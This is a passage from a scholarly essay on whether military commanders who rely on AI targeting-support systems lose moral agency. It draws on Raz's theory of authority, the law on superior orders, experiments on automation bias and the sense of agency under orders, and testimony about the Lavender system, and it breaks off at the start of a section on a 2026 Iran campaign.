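Joseph Raz offers a defence of reliance that does not depend on who wrote the software. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. The philosophical anarchist Robert Paul Wolff thought that nothing could, and held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy (Gur 2024, *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*). Raz's answer is the *normal justification thesis*. Roughly, a party has legitimate authority over a person if that person would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the party's directives than by following their own judgement. The directives then replace the person's own assessment of those reasons instead of adding to it.

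Deferring to a decision-support system makes sense when the commander has nothing to add to its assessment. Suppose a system correctly identifies how 87 of 100 houses are being used. If the commander overrules it on 20 houses and is right about eight of them, while the system was right about the other twelve, the number of correct answers falls to 83. But if the commander overrules it on only five houses, after local informants report that the occupants have moved out, and is right about four, the number rises to 90.

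On Raz's view, a person who defers still acts on their own reasons, and has used their own judgement to choose whom to follow. He even accepts that our actions can fit our reasons better when we don't reason first, as when a driver brakes before having time to think.

Stephen Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that good results are the wrong kind of reason for authority, because someone doesn't gain a right to people's obedience just because they would do better by obeying. A neighbour who knows when I should prune my roses still has no right to order me to do it. This objection matters less for software, which has no right to obedience but can produce estimates worth following without one. A closer comparison is Linda Zagzebski's idea of authority over belief, which McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, describes as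 a parallel to authority over action.

An important limit on Raz's view is that people must be able to know that the source is better than they are. Placani examines and criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Searching enough houses could establish that a system is better than people at judging what a house is used for, but no comparable test could establish that it is better at judging proportionality. Experienced officers disagree so much about proportionality that matching a panel of them might show only that the system resembles that panel.

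The other limit is what Raz calls the independence condition. *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority* discusses how it relates to his normal justification thesis. On some matters, such as choosing a spouse, it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. An attack on a house where civilians live is a much less obvious example, because the civilians have every reason to prefer a correct decision to an independent one. If commanders may not defer to a system about proportionality, the reason cannot be their interest in running their own lives.

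### Moral deference

Most people will take a doctor's word about a dose, but many would find it strange to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a wise friend thinks so. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, forthcoming in the philosophy journal Ergo, compares this unease with Wolff's anarchism. Critics of moral deference believe we have a duty to form our own moral beliefs, and so to bear responsibility for them and for what we do because of them.

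David Enoch defends moral deference by arguing that people who know a friend judges certain moral questions better than they do, but still insist on their own view, put others at greater risk of being wronged. This argument is powerful in war. A commander who has lost three soldiers that morning and knows that anger affects his judgement may be right to follow a recommendation not to attack from a colleague, or even a program. But the argument again depends on knowing who judges better. It is strongest when people have evidence of a particular weakness in their own judgement, and it does not justify deferring to a system on proportionality in general.

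Alison Hills objects that someone who defers may come to know *that* an act is wrong without understanding *why*. Understanding involves being able to explain the conclusion and to draw the right one in a similar case. This has a practical use in targeting, because of the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be excessive.

Suppose the system classes the attack on the house as proportionate because the enemy has nobody to replace its commander. An hour later, a radio intercept shows that an able deputy has taken over. An attacking commander who understood the system's reasoning will see at once that it no longer holds, while one who remembers only the word "proportionate" may think the intercept irrelevant. The system could watch for such changes itself, but a commander who follows its revisions as blindly as its first answer will miss any mistake the system misses.

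Deferring to the system about what the house is being used for is therefore much easier to defend than deferring to it about whether six deaths would be excessive. A recommendation on proportionality is most useful for its reasons, which a commander can examine and adopt. The commander may also reasonably give some weight to the system's verdict, for instance by reconsidering whenever it differs from their own.

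### A test for delegation

A careful commander and a careless one may sign the same order, so delegation is hard to see from outside. The approval rate proves little, because someone who approves 100 sound recommendations out of 100 may have judged every one of them. A better test keeps the recommendation fixed and changes the facts:

1. Choose one question, such as whether the deaths would be excessive, and check that it was this person's job to settle it. If it wasn't, relying on the system for the answer is not delegation.
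2. Imagine that some fact had been different in a way that clearly ought to reverse the answer. The person could have found this out by a feasible check, but the system made the same recommendation anyway.
3. Ask whether the person would have noticed, and whether the attack would then have stopped. If the person would not have noticed, they delegated the question to the system.

In the house example, the changed fact might be a report in the file that the enemy captured its own commander's rival and moved its meetings elsewhere, or that the enemy commander surrendered that morning. The careful commander in Version B reads about the surrender and calls off the attack. The commander who looks only for the word "proportionate" still signs, as does the commander in Version C, who never opens the file. The test gives the same result if a trusted lawyer made the recommendation.

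The test works best with clear changes, since reasonable commanders would disagree about whether seven deaths instead of six should reverse the answer. It also allows for degrees of delegation. A commander who skims the file might notice 60 civilians but miss a note that the house is now a clinic, and has delegated more of the question than one who would notice both. Not all delegation that the test identifies is wrong. A commander may delegate the question to a deputy with the time and training to answer it, in which case we should apply the test to the deputy.

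A commander might read about the surrender, want to cancel the attack, and still sign because headquarters has ordered the unit to carry out every recommendation. This commander has made the judgement rather than delegating it, but headquarters has overruled it in advance.

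## Obedience, refusal and the freedom to spare an enemy

When headquarters orders a unit to carry out every recommendation from a decision-support system, the officer who approves one is obeying a superior. Soldiers obey orders every day, and armies can punish them for refusing. Critics of the dignity argument can therefore object that military life already leaves soldiers so little moral autonomy that the system can take away hardly any more. If they are right, the argument either fails or condemns military discipline as a whole.

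### Kant's officer

The objection has some support from Kant, on whom the agency account relies most. His essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) urges people to leave a state of immaturity in which they cannot think without someone else's guidance. He blames this state on laziness and cowardice, since it is easy to let a book do one's thinking and a pastor act as one's conscience. Yet he also holds that an officer on duty "must obey" an order without questioning whether it is appropriate or useful.

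Kant reconciles these views by distinguishing two uses of reason. People use reason *privately* when they act in a post entrusted to them, and the state may restrict this tightly. They use it *publicly* when they address the reading public as scholars, and this must always be free. So the officer carries out the order, but may afterwards publish criticisms of how the army is run.

This helps the objection less than it seems to. Kant's officer has been ordered to do something specific, whereas the commander in the house example has the job of deciding whether to attack, which requires judgment. Kant also limits what officeholders can be required to do. A pastor may teach doctrines he doubts, but would have to resign if he found them contrary to the nature of religion. Kant does not discuss an officer whose orders are criminal, but the pastor's case suggests that an officer's duty to obey also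 has limits.

Operators of modern targeting systems also have little of the freedom that Kant's officer has off duty. Armies keep target files and much of the software secret, so an operator who thinks the system undercounts civilians usually cannot publish the evidence. An operator who also cannot raise the problem on duty has less room to use reason than Kant thought an officer should have. Kant's essay ends with the hope that governments will treat people, "who are now more than machines, in accord with their dignity".

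### The law on superior orders

In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission restated the principles behind the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders. Under Principle IV, people of any rank who act on the orders of a government or superior remain responsible under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible".

Lawyers disagree about when a moral choice is possible. Dražen Erdemović, who helped to shoot prisoners near Srebrenica in 1995, said his own side would have killed him if he had refused. In 1997 the ICTY's appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people.

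Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty establishing the International Criminal Court, allows a narrow defence of superior orders. It applies only if the person was legally obliged to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes.

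An order to shoot prisoners would fail the third condition. An order to bomb the house with six civilians inside might well pass it, because reasonable commanders could disagree about whether the harm is excessive. Under the law, the pilot should therefore refuse in flagrant cases but can rely on superiors in many close ones. This presupposes that soldiers of every rank have moral autonomy, though only within a small area.

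The commander has much more freedom than those who carry out the attack, because Article 57 requires whoever decides on it to weigh the civilian harm. A commander who is free to decide whether to attack the house cannot plead orders as a defence. The objection from obedience is therefore less plausible for those who decide on attacks, who are the main concern of the dignity argument, than for those who carry them out.

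### Experiments on acting under orders

A critic could answer that the law pretends soldiers are free, and that people under orders don't really experience their actions as their own. Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, has tested the second claim.

*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which pairs of civilian volunteers took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could press a key that took money from the victim or, in another group, gave the victim a painful electric shock. Either harm increased the agent's pay. In one condition the agent chose freely, and in the other an experimenter stood beside the agent and gave an order before every trial.

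After each key press, a tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and the agent estimated the delay. People tend to perceive this delay as shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one. Researchers therefore use the estimates as an indirect measure of the *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. Because people may play down their responsibility to avoid blame, researchers don't rely only on direct questions.

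The agents' estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 under orders. The estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those for passive movements. In a second experiment, agents rated their own responsibility at 87 per cent when free and 35 per cent under orders, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone when they were obeying.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, added a third volunteer as "commander" and found that the sense of agency fell in people who gave orders as well as in those who received them. A chain of command may therefore contain nobody who fully feels that its actions are their own.

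In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) used the shock task with 39 civilian students and 38 first-year officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Orders reduced the civilians' sense of agency but did not significantly change the cadets', which was already low when they chose freely. Whether the orders came from an army captain in uniform or a civilian scientist made no difference.

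A second study compared three military groups. The 27 privates, like the first-year cadets, had a similar sense of agency whether they chose freely or followed orders. The 30 senior cadets, who had about five years of officer training, resembled civilians in feeling more agency when they chose freely. The researchers suggest that training officers to be accountable may restore the sense of agency that life as a subordinate reduces.

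This is plausible but unproven, because the researchers compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through their training. The senior cadets also had master's degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate. The academy does not seem to simply keep the cadets with the strongest sense of agency, since the first-year cadets who stayed had a weaker one than those who left. Caspar, Rovai and colleagues later compared officer cadets with civilians in a brain scanner (*Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, 2025). One of the researchers, Axel Cleeremans, warned in AlphaGalileo's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* that the results might not hold for soldiers who merely execute orders.

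If the training explanation is right, the critic's argument does not apply to commanders. They would have an ordinary sense of agency when left to decide, so a system that took over their decisions could still reduce it.

### Sense of agency and moral agency

Moral agency is a capacity that a person can have without the feeling these experiments measure. The volunteers in the 2016 experiments gave longer estimates under orders whether or not they harmed anyone. The measure therefore responds to being told what to do, and does not indicate how well someone is thinking about right and wrong.

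Refusals are more direct evidence of moral agency, but Caspar's earlier volunteers almost never refused. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, encouraged refusal by telling participants they did not have to follow instructions. In each run, an experimenter gave the participant 80 orders to shock a stranger and 40 orders not to. The 53 Belgian officer cadets disobeyed less often than the 56 civilians. Those who refused many orders to cause pain gave moral reasons and reported guilt and sadness.

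When the cadets refused to hurt the victim, they had a weaker sense of agency than civilians who also refused. Yet refusing an authority in order to protect a stranger is about as clear a use of moral agency as a laboratory can produce. Perhaps the cadets felt compelled by conscience; people who take a moral stand often say they had no choice. Whatever the explanation, we cannot conclude from a low score on this measure that someone has stopped acting as a moral agent.

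The experiments show that instructions can greatly reduce how responsible people feel. This might make people less inclined to question what they are doing, but none of these studies shows that it does.

### How a recommendation differs from an order

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot experiment testing whether advice from a machine has a similar effect. Thirty-one Belgian cadets played drone operators. In the difficult trials, an attack would kill an enemy but might also kill allied soldiers nearby, while holding fire would result in five allied deaths. The cadets worked with no advice, with a scale showing the risk to allies, or with a yes-or-no recommendation.

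On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets' average rating of their own responsibility was 84 without advice, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The share of attacks and the estimates of the delay before a tone did not change significantly. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, felt responsibility fell from 92 to 79, much less than the fall from 87 to 35 under orders in Caspar's experiment. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but people seem to keep most, though not all, of their feeling of responsibility when they receive a recommendation. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), a later study, also found that people felt less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs.

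Following a recommendation may feel much like obeying an order, but in law it is less of an excuse. An order comes from a superior, who can be held to account for giving it. Software is not a superior, and nobody is legally obliged to obey it, so a commander cannot claim the defence in Article 33 because software recommended an attack.

A language model's recommendation is in some ways easier to question than a superior's order. A commander can ask the model for its reasons repeatedly without annoying anyone, whereas a lieutenant who keeps questioning a colonel risks a bad report. But the colonel can take responsibility for the answer, reconsider and withdraw the order. If the model's reasons turn out to be poor, it may be that no one ever believed them.

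A commander can reject a system's recommendation without disobeying anyone, because the decision remains the commander's. Rejection becomes disobedience if a superior has lawfully ordered the unit to follow the system. In an intermediate case, headquarters might let commanders approve an attack with one click but require a written explanation for every rejection, and consider the number of rejections when deciding promotions. Commanders who reject attacks would not be disobeying an order, but they would have good reason to fear being passed over for promotion.

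People may also mistake advice for an instruction even without such pressure. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which cadets received moral advice from a robot or a person, one cadet described changing an answer to follow the adviser's "request of minimizing death". In early trials for the experiment by Tricoche and colleagues, participants never disobeyed in the scanner because they thought disobeying would spoil the study, so the researchers began telling participants that the decision was theirs. A commander's power to reject a recommendation may likewise have little effect until superiors say plainly that they expect commanders to use it.

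### Soldiers who would not shoot

Commanders can reject an attack because they think it is unlawful or that the system has made a mistake. They can also reject one that is lawful and accurate. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base an argument against autonomous weapons on this second kind of refusal. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons would follow IHL at least as well as people do:

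1. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them.
2. A person who may lawfully shoot can therefore decide not to, whether from compassion, on principle or on impulse.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such freedom. Once someone deploys it, it attacks whatever lawful targets its program selects.
4. Dignity includes being able to shape one's own life, and believing that human choices have not all been settled in advance. This applies to the soldier who attacks and to the enemy who hopes to be spared.
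5. So there is a strong objection to autonomous weapons even if they never break the law. Only a large reduction in suffering could outweigh it.

Their examples come from the philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which discusses five soldiers who were unwilling to shoot an enemy they could lawfully have killed. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a man jump out of a trench, probably with a message for an officer, and run along the parapet holding up his trousers. Orwell did not fire. He admitted he was a poor shot, but said the trousers were part of the reason, since a man in that state is "visibly a fellow-creature". Walzer thinks such refusals show what it means to say that an enemy has a right to life.

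Another of Walzer's soldiers, the poet Robert Graves, was sniping in the First World War when he saw a German taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. Graves avoided an act he found repugnant, but he did not spare the man. Someone who wants to spare an enemy has to stop the attack rather than leave the decision to a person or system that will go ahead with it.

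The argument's first premise is correct, but it concerns only what IHL allows armies to do. A country's military law can still require a particular soldier to fire. Orwell had gone to Spain to shoot fascists, but he mentions no order to shoot this one, so he could let the man go without disobeying. A gunner lawfully ordered to shell a trench has no comparable right to show mercy. Commanders have more freedom to spare an enemy because their orders usually leave them some choice of targets.

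Shany and Shereshevsky also overvalue choice made without reasons, such as the possibility that a soldier will spare someone out of "sheer whim". An army could build a weapon that spared one lawful target in twenty at random. That would leave the outcome open and give every target some hope, but it would be a strange way to respect anyone's dignity. Orwell's decision is admirable because he responded to something about the man. The freedom to spare an enemy matters, and is part of moral agency, because it lets people act on reasons that the law leaves out.

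### Mercy with a recommendation on the screen

Shany and Shereshevsky do not think their argument applies directly to decision-support systems, for two reasons. First, they assume people defer to a system because they believe it is better at judging whether a target is lawful. A commander can accept that judgement and still decline to attack, and deferring is itself a choice. Second, they are concerned with the formal ability to refuse, not freedom from outside pressure. Soldiers have always faced pressure from comrades and superiors, and courts still hold them responsible.

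The first reason works well for a system that only classifies targets as lawful or unlawful. Suppose the civilians have left the house, and drone video shows the enemy commander alone in the yard, hanging out washing. If the system reports that he is a lawful target, that leaves open whether to kill him. But a system that recommends an attack has moved from what the law permits to what the attacking commander should do, and a hurried reader may not notice the difference.

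The second reason is less persuasive. Principle IV refers to whether a moral choice was *in fact* possible, which depends on more than formal powers. Orwell held his fire because he saw the trousers. In Version C, the commander has the formal power to spare the man in the yard, but a line on a list with a score of 0.87 does not show the washing, and the commander has no time to look at the man. A purely formal test would treat Versions B and C alike, although only the commander in Version B has a realistic chance to notice a reason for restraint.

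Shany and Shereshevsky also worry that autonomous weapons will lead armies to use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, and they acknowledge in a footnote that target-identification software could contribute to this. When analysts found only a few targets a week, many enemy soldiers survived because nobody had found them. If software finds hundreds, fewer will survive by luck, and restraint will depend more on people deciding to hold back.

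### Cruelty, emotion and error

The freedom that let Orwell spare an enemy also lets soldiers murder prisoners. Heller argues that anyone who counts soldiers' compassion against a more accurate weapon must also count all the occasions when soldiers show none and deliberately kill civilians. Caspar's first experiment in 2016 gives a small example of how people can use freedom. Agents who could choose freely gave the victim a painful shock in about 31 of 60 trials. Among agents who had been victims first, those who had received more shocks gave more.

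Someone who values the freedom to show mercy can reply that this freedom does not require an equal freedom to be cruel. The law permits mercy but forbids murder, and an army could use its systems in the same way. Software could restrain a vengeful commander by delaying an attack that appears unlawful until a senior officer has reviewed it. It would never push a reluctant commander into attacking, so commanders would remain free to show mercy.

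Mercy raises two other problems that the reply does not address. It can be partial, because soldiers may more readily see a fellow creature in an enemy who looks or behaves like them. It can also lead to other people's deaths. The man with the trousers may have been carrying orders for an attack on Orwell's comrades, and the enemy commander in the yard may organise an ambush tomorrow. Commanders who spare an enemy have to consider the soldiers who might die as a result, so mercy is not always the better choice.

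Emotion may help with such decisions. Wilson (2025) argues in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, a post on the ICRC's blog, that empathy and caution help people judge complicated situations and restrain violence. Wilson accepts that emotions can also lead to revenge killings, but replies that AI is arguably no more predictable than people because nobody can fully explain its outputs. This does not follow, since staff can learn how often a system is wrong without knowing how it works. A better defence of emotion is that it affects what people notice. A commander who dreads killing a family is more likely to ask for another look at the house, though one who fears an ambush may see enemies who are not there.

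Judgement can also fail without any cruelty. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that machines should inform lethal decisions but people should make them, and thinks that software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome. The incident is better evidence for the value of such software than for the reliability of human judgement. A warning that the reports conflicted would have given Ramos a reason to pause, but a recommendation to fire, added to three reports pointing the same way, would have made it even harder to hold fire.

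## What is known about how people decide with these tools

Experiments and evidence from operations can test whether a recommendation makes it harder to hold fire. They can also test the factual half of premise 3, which claims that some uses of decision-support systems displace people's judgement while leaving them formally in charge. The usual explanation for this displacement is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's output despite having good reason to rely on it.

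Most studies of these errors measure accuracy, or how often people with a tool reach the right answer. Accuracy doesn't measure moral agency, since people can think hard about an attack and still get it wrong, or approve one without reading the details and be right. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. On this account, the crew exercised their own judgement and reached the wrong answer.

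### Civilians who take a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the widest survey, of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look and some features were hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

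Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

Changing one's answer is not necessarily a sign of bias, because the advice was often right. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing use little judgement that a machine could replace, and it makes sense for them to listen to a tested source.

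The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), in which 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online played drone operators. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

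When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Accuracy in these cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, which is below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that its advice was random.

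These participants could not look at the marked image again, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident initially. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they are uncertain and cannot check, as the hurried team in Version C is. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. It also tested memory, not moral reasoning. Still, participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies", so some reluctance to kill remained despite the robot's influence.

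### Cadets and serving personnel

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. An analysis that included only trials where the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences between the groups, gave predicted rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

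The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, and whether the source was a person or an AI made little difference. This is a sensible way to treat advice, but we can't tell whether they learned it at West Point, because they differed from the civilians in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot, and the cadets scored much higher when practicing the task. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but not for everything that distinguishes people who choose a military academy.

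In both groups, Kahn and colleagues classed about 45 per cent of trials as algorithm aversion, meaning the participant did not follow correct advice. This figure probably exaggerates the distrust. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the roughly 524 expected if the analysis included every easy round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). In that case, many of the apparent rejections came from cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it.

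People may ignore a machine when they can see for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 Australian officer cadets in charge of a simulated remote weapon. The cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions.

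Comparing such different experiments is risky, but a plausible explanation is that the Australian cadets trusted what they could see, while Holbrook's participants no longer had anything to look at. A commander several kilometres from the house who relies on a score and a summary is more like Holbrook's participants. Drone video and time to watch it would bring the commander's situation closer to that of the cadets.

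The largest military experiments suggest algorithm aversion. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a replica of a targeting decision-support system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. More specifically, Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference.

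This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers simply do what a computer recommends. The personnel were most wary of the software when many civilians might die, so they were still paying attention to those lives. But the comparison is between software and an intelligence officer, and people can trust the software less while checking neither enough. According to the abstract, more detail led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but it might also have reassured people without making them think. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

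Shereshevsky calls for caution because this is a single study with clear limits. A commenter on Schneier on Security wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Another commenter, summarising the full paper, noted that more vengeful participants approved more strikes. If so, their own attitudes still affected their decisions.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These officers, too, were selective, and said they trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, and left people some control. But the survey measured attitudes towards hypothetical systems, and a tired officer with sound views about oversight can still sign off without reading.

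Neither this research nor the small Belgian experiment in which cadets played drone operators establishes that military personnel habitually obey machines. But these studies provide little evidence about the effects of fatigue or a high volume of decisions. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, each Australian cadet judged only 12 clips, and no one in either study had a daily quota.

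Organisational decisions, as well as individual bias, can displace judgement. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case senior officers' decisions would be at fault. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts ordinary automation bias, in which the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one, with a problem in how work is organised. An organisation that values speed over deliberation may design its work so that the alternatives are removed before the commander knows there was a choice. An experiment that shows every participant the whole case cannot detect this removal.

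### Advice on a moral question

Most of these experiments mainly tested whether people could identify what was in front of them. *Robots in the moral loop* studied a decision closer to judging whether six deaths would be excessive. For three months, 62 US cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser, which was a talking robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. They then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean about six million deaths and sacrificing all the civilians about four million, with three compromises in between.

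After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers, and the share was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot (49 per cent) or a person (48 per cent). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians at the soldiers' expense. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their answers again, and 16 of those returned to their original choice.

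The cadets had the same facts throughout, so *Robots in the moral loop* is evidence that advice can steer a moral judgement, but weaker evidence that advice can replace it. In their explanations, cadets mentioned the number of deaths, the duty to protect people and their own values, as well as trust in the adviser. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a reason they had neglected is using moral agency. Many cadets changed their minds twice in one sitting, which suggests that they held their views loosely. But every cadet received advice, so we don't know how many would have changed their answers if the researchers had asked the same question three times without giving any.

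The similar results for robot and human advisers support the earlier conclusion that the dignity argument is not specific to AI, since a cadet who defers to whoever spoke last has the same problem whether the adviser is an officer or a machine.

### The Lavender testimony

The best-known account of real operations comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 about the army's use of Lavender in Gaza. According to the NZ Herald, Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man, and felt that a human reviewer added only a stamp of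 approval.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives.

The military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if staff broke the rules or followed them only in form. The military's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the percentage scores. But the testimony of six anonymous officers cannot establish how common 20-second reviews were. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the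 use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted.

Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, the reviewers may not have exercised much judgement. When a commander sets a cut-off score, as with the houses scored above 0.8, someone else is left to consider whether a particular man is a fighter.

We can learn from testimony what question the reviewers asked themselves, which accuracy figures don't show. If the officer checked only whether the target was a man, the officer would have missed a note in the file saying he was a paramedic, and by the changed-fact test that would be delegation. But such testimony is not neutral, because an officer who regrets an attack has a motive to say there was never anything to decide, and an army under investigation has a motive to say its analysts checked everything.

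Participants in the Israeli experiments in *Black Box Warfare* knew when their information came from a machine, and were more cautious as a result. According to the *NZ Herald*, however, reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was produced. A general who does not know that intelligence came from a machine has no reason to be more cautious than usual, which limits what we can infer from the experiments.

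### How much time, and how many errors

The dispute over the 20 seconds matters because the time available for each nomination falls quickly as the number of nominations grows. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, one reviewer can take 12 minutes over each of 40 nominations, or 72 seconds over each of 400. At 20 seconds each, the reviewer could get through 1,440.

Even 40 nominations are too many by the half-hour standard in the house example, because one team could properly examine only 16 in a shift. A reviewer can give hard cases more time, but only by taking it from the rest. If 20 of the 400 nominations get ten minutes each, the other 380 get about 44 seconds each. Someone also has to decide which 20 are hard, and if the software does, it influences which attacks receive human judgement.

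Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a traditional process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. An army could hire more reviewers to keep up. The time available also sets only an upper limit on how much a reviewer thinks. Seventy-two seconds may be enough to confirm that an object in an empty desert is a tank, and a bored reviewer can waste a full 12 minutes. But reviewers cannot weigh the lives of six people in a file if they have not had time to open it.

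Taking more time over a review does not guarantee greater accuracy. Suppose that 10 of 100 nominations are wrong. A reviewer who quickly approves them all makes 10 mistakes. A second reviewer spends longer examining them and catches three of the errors, but also rejects five sound nominations, and so makes 12 mistakes.

| | Approves everything | Examines and rejects eight |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks approved | 100 | 92 |
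| Wrong targets among them | 10 | 7 |
| Sound nominations rejected | 0 | 5 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 90 | 88 |

The second reviewer makes more mistakes but approves three fewer attacks on the wrong target. Which reviewer does better depends on how bad a wrongful attack is compared with a missed opportunity. If it is *w* times as bad, the first reviewer's mistakes add up to 10*w* and the second's to 7*w* + 5, so the second does better whenever *w* is greater than 5/3. Many people would set *w* far higher when the wrong target is a family, and the law of war forbids the wrongful attack but does not require the sound one. However, an enemy who escapes because of a missed opportunity may go on to kill someone.

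The second reviewer also shows some skill, since rejecting eight nominations at random would catch fewer than one error on average. But the table doesn't show which reviewer exercised moral agency. The first might have read all 100 files carefully and still misjudged ten, while the second might have looked only for blurred photographs without ever thinking about who would die.

Better software could make people both more accurate and less attentive. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a system were wrong once in 1,000 nominations, a reviewer could go for weeks without catching an error and reasonably stop expecting to find one. Civilians might be much safer than before, but the reviewer's signature would become weaker evidence that a person had carefully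 checked the nomination.

### Iran and the school at Minab

The 2026 US campaign against Iran provides evidence of use on a much larger scale. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports roughly 1,000 targets a day and more strikes in 100 hours than in the first six months of the conflict against the Islamic State.

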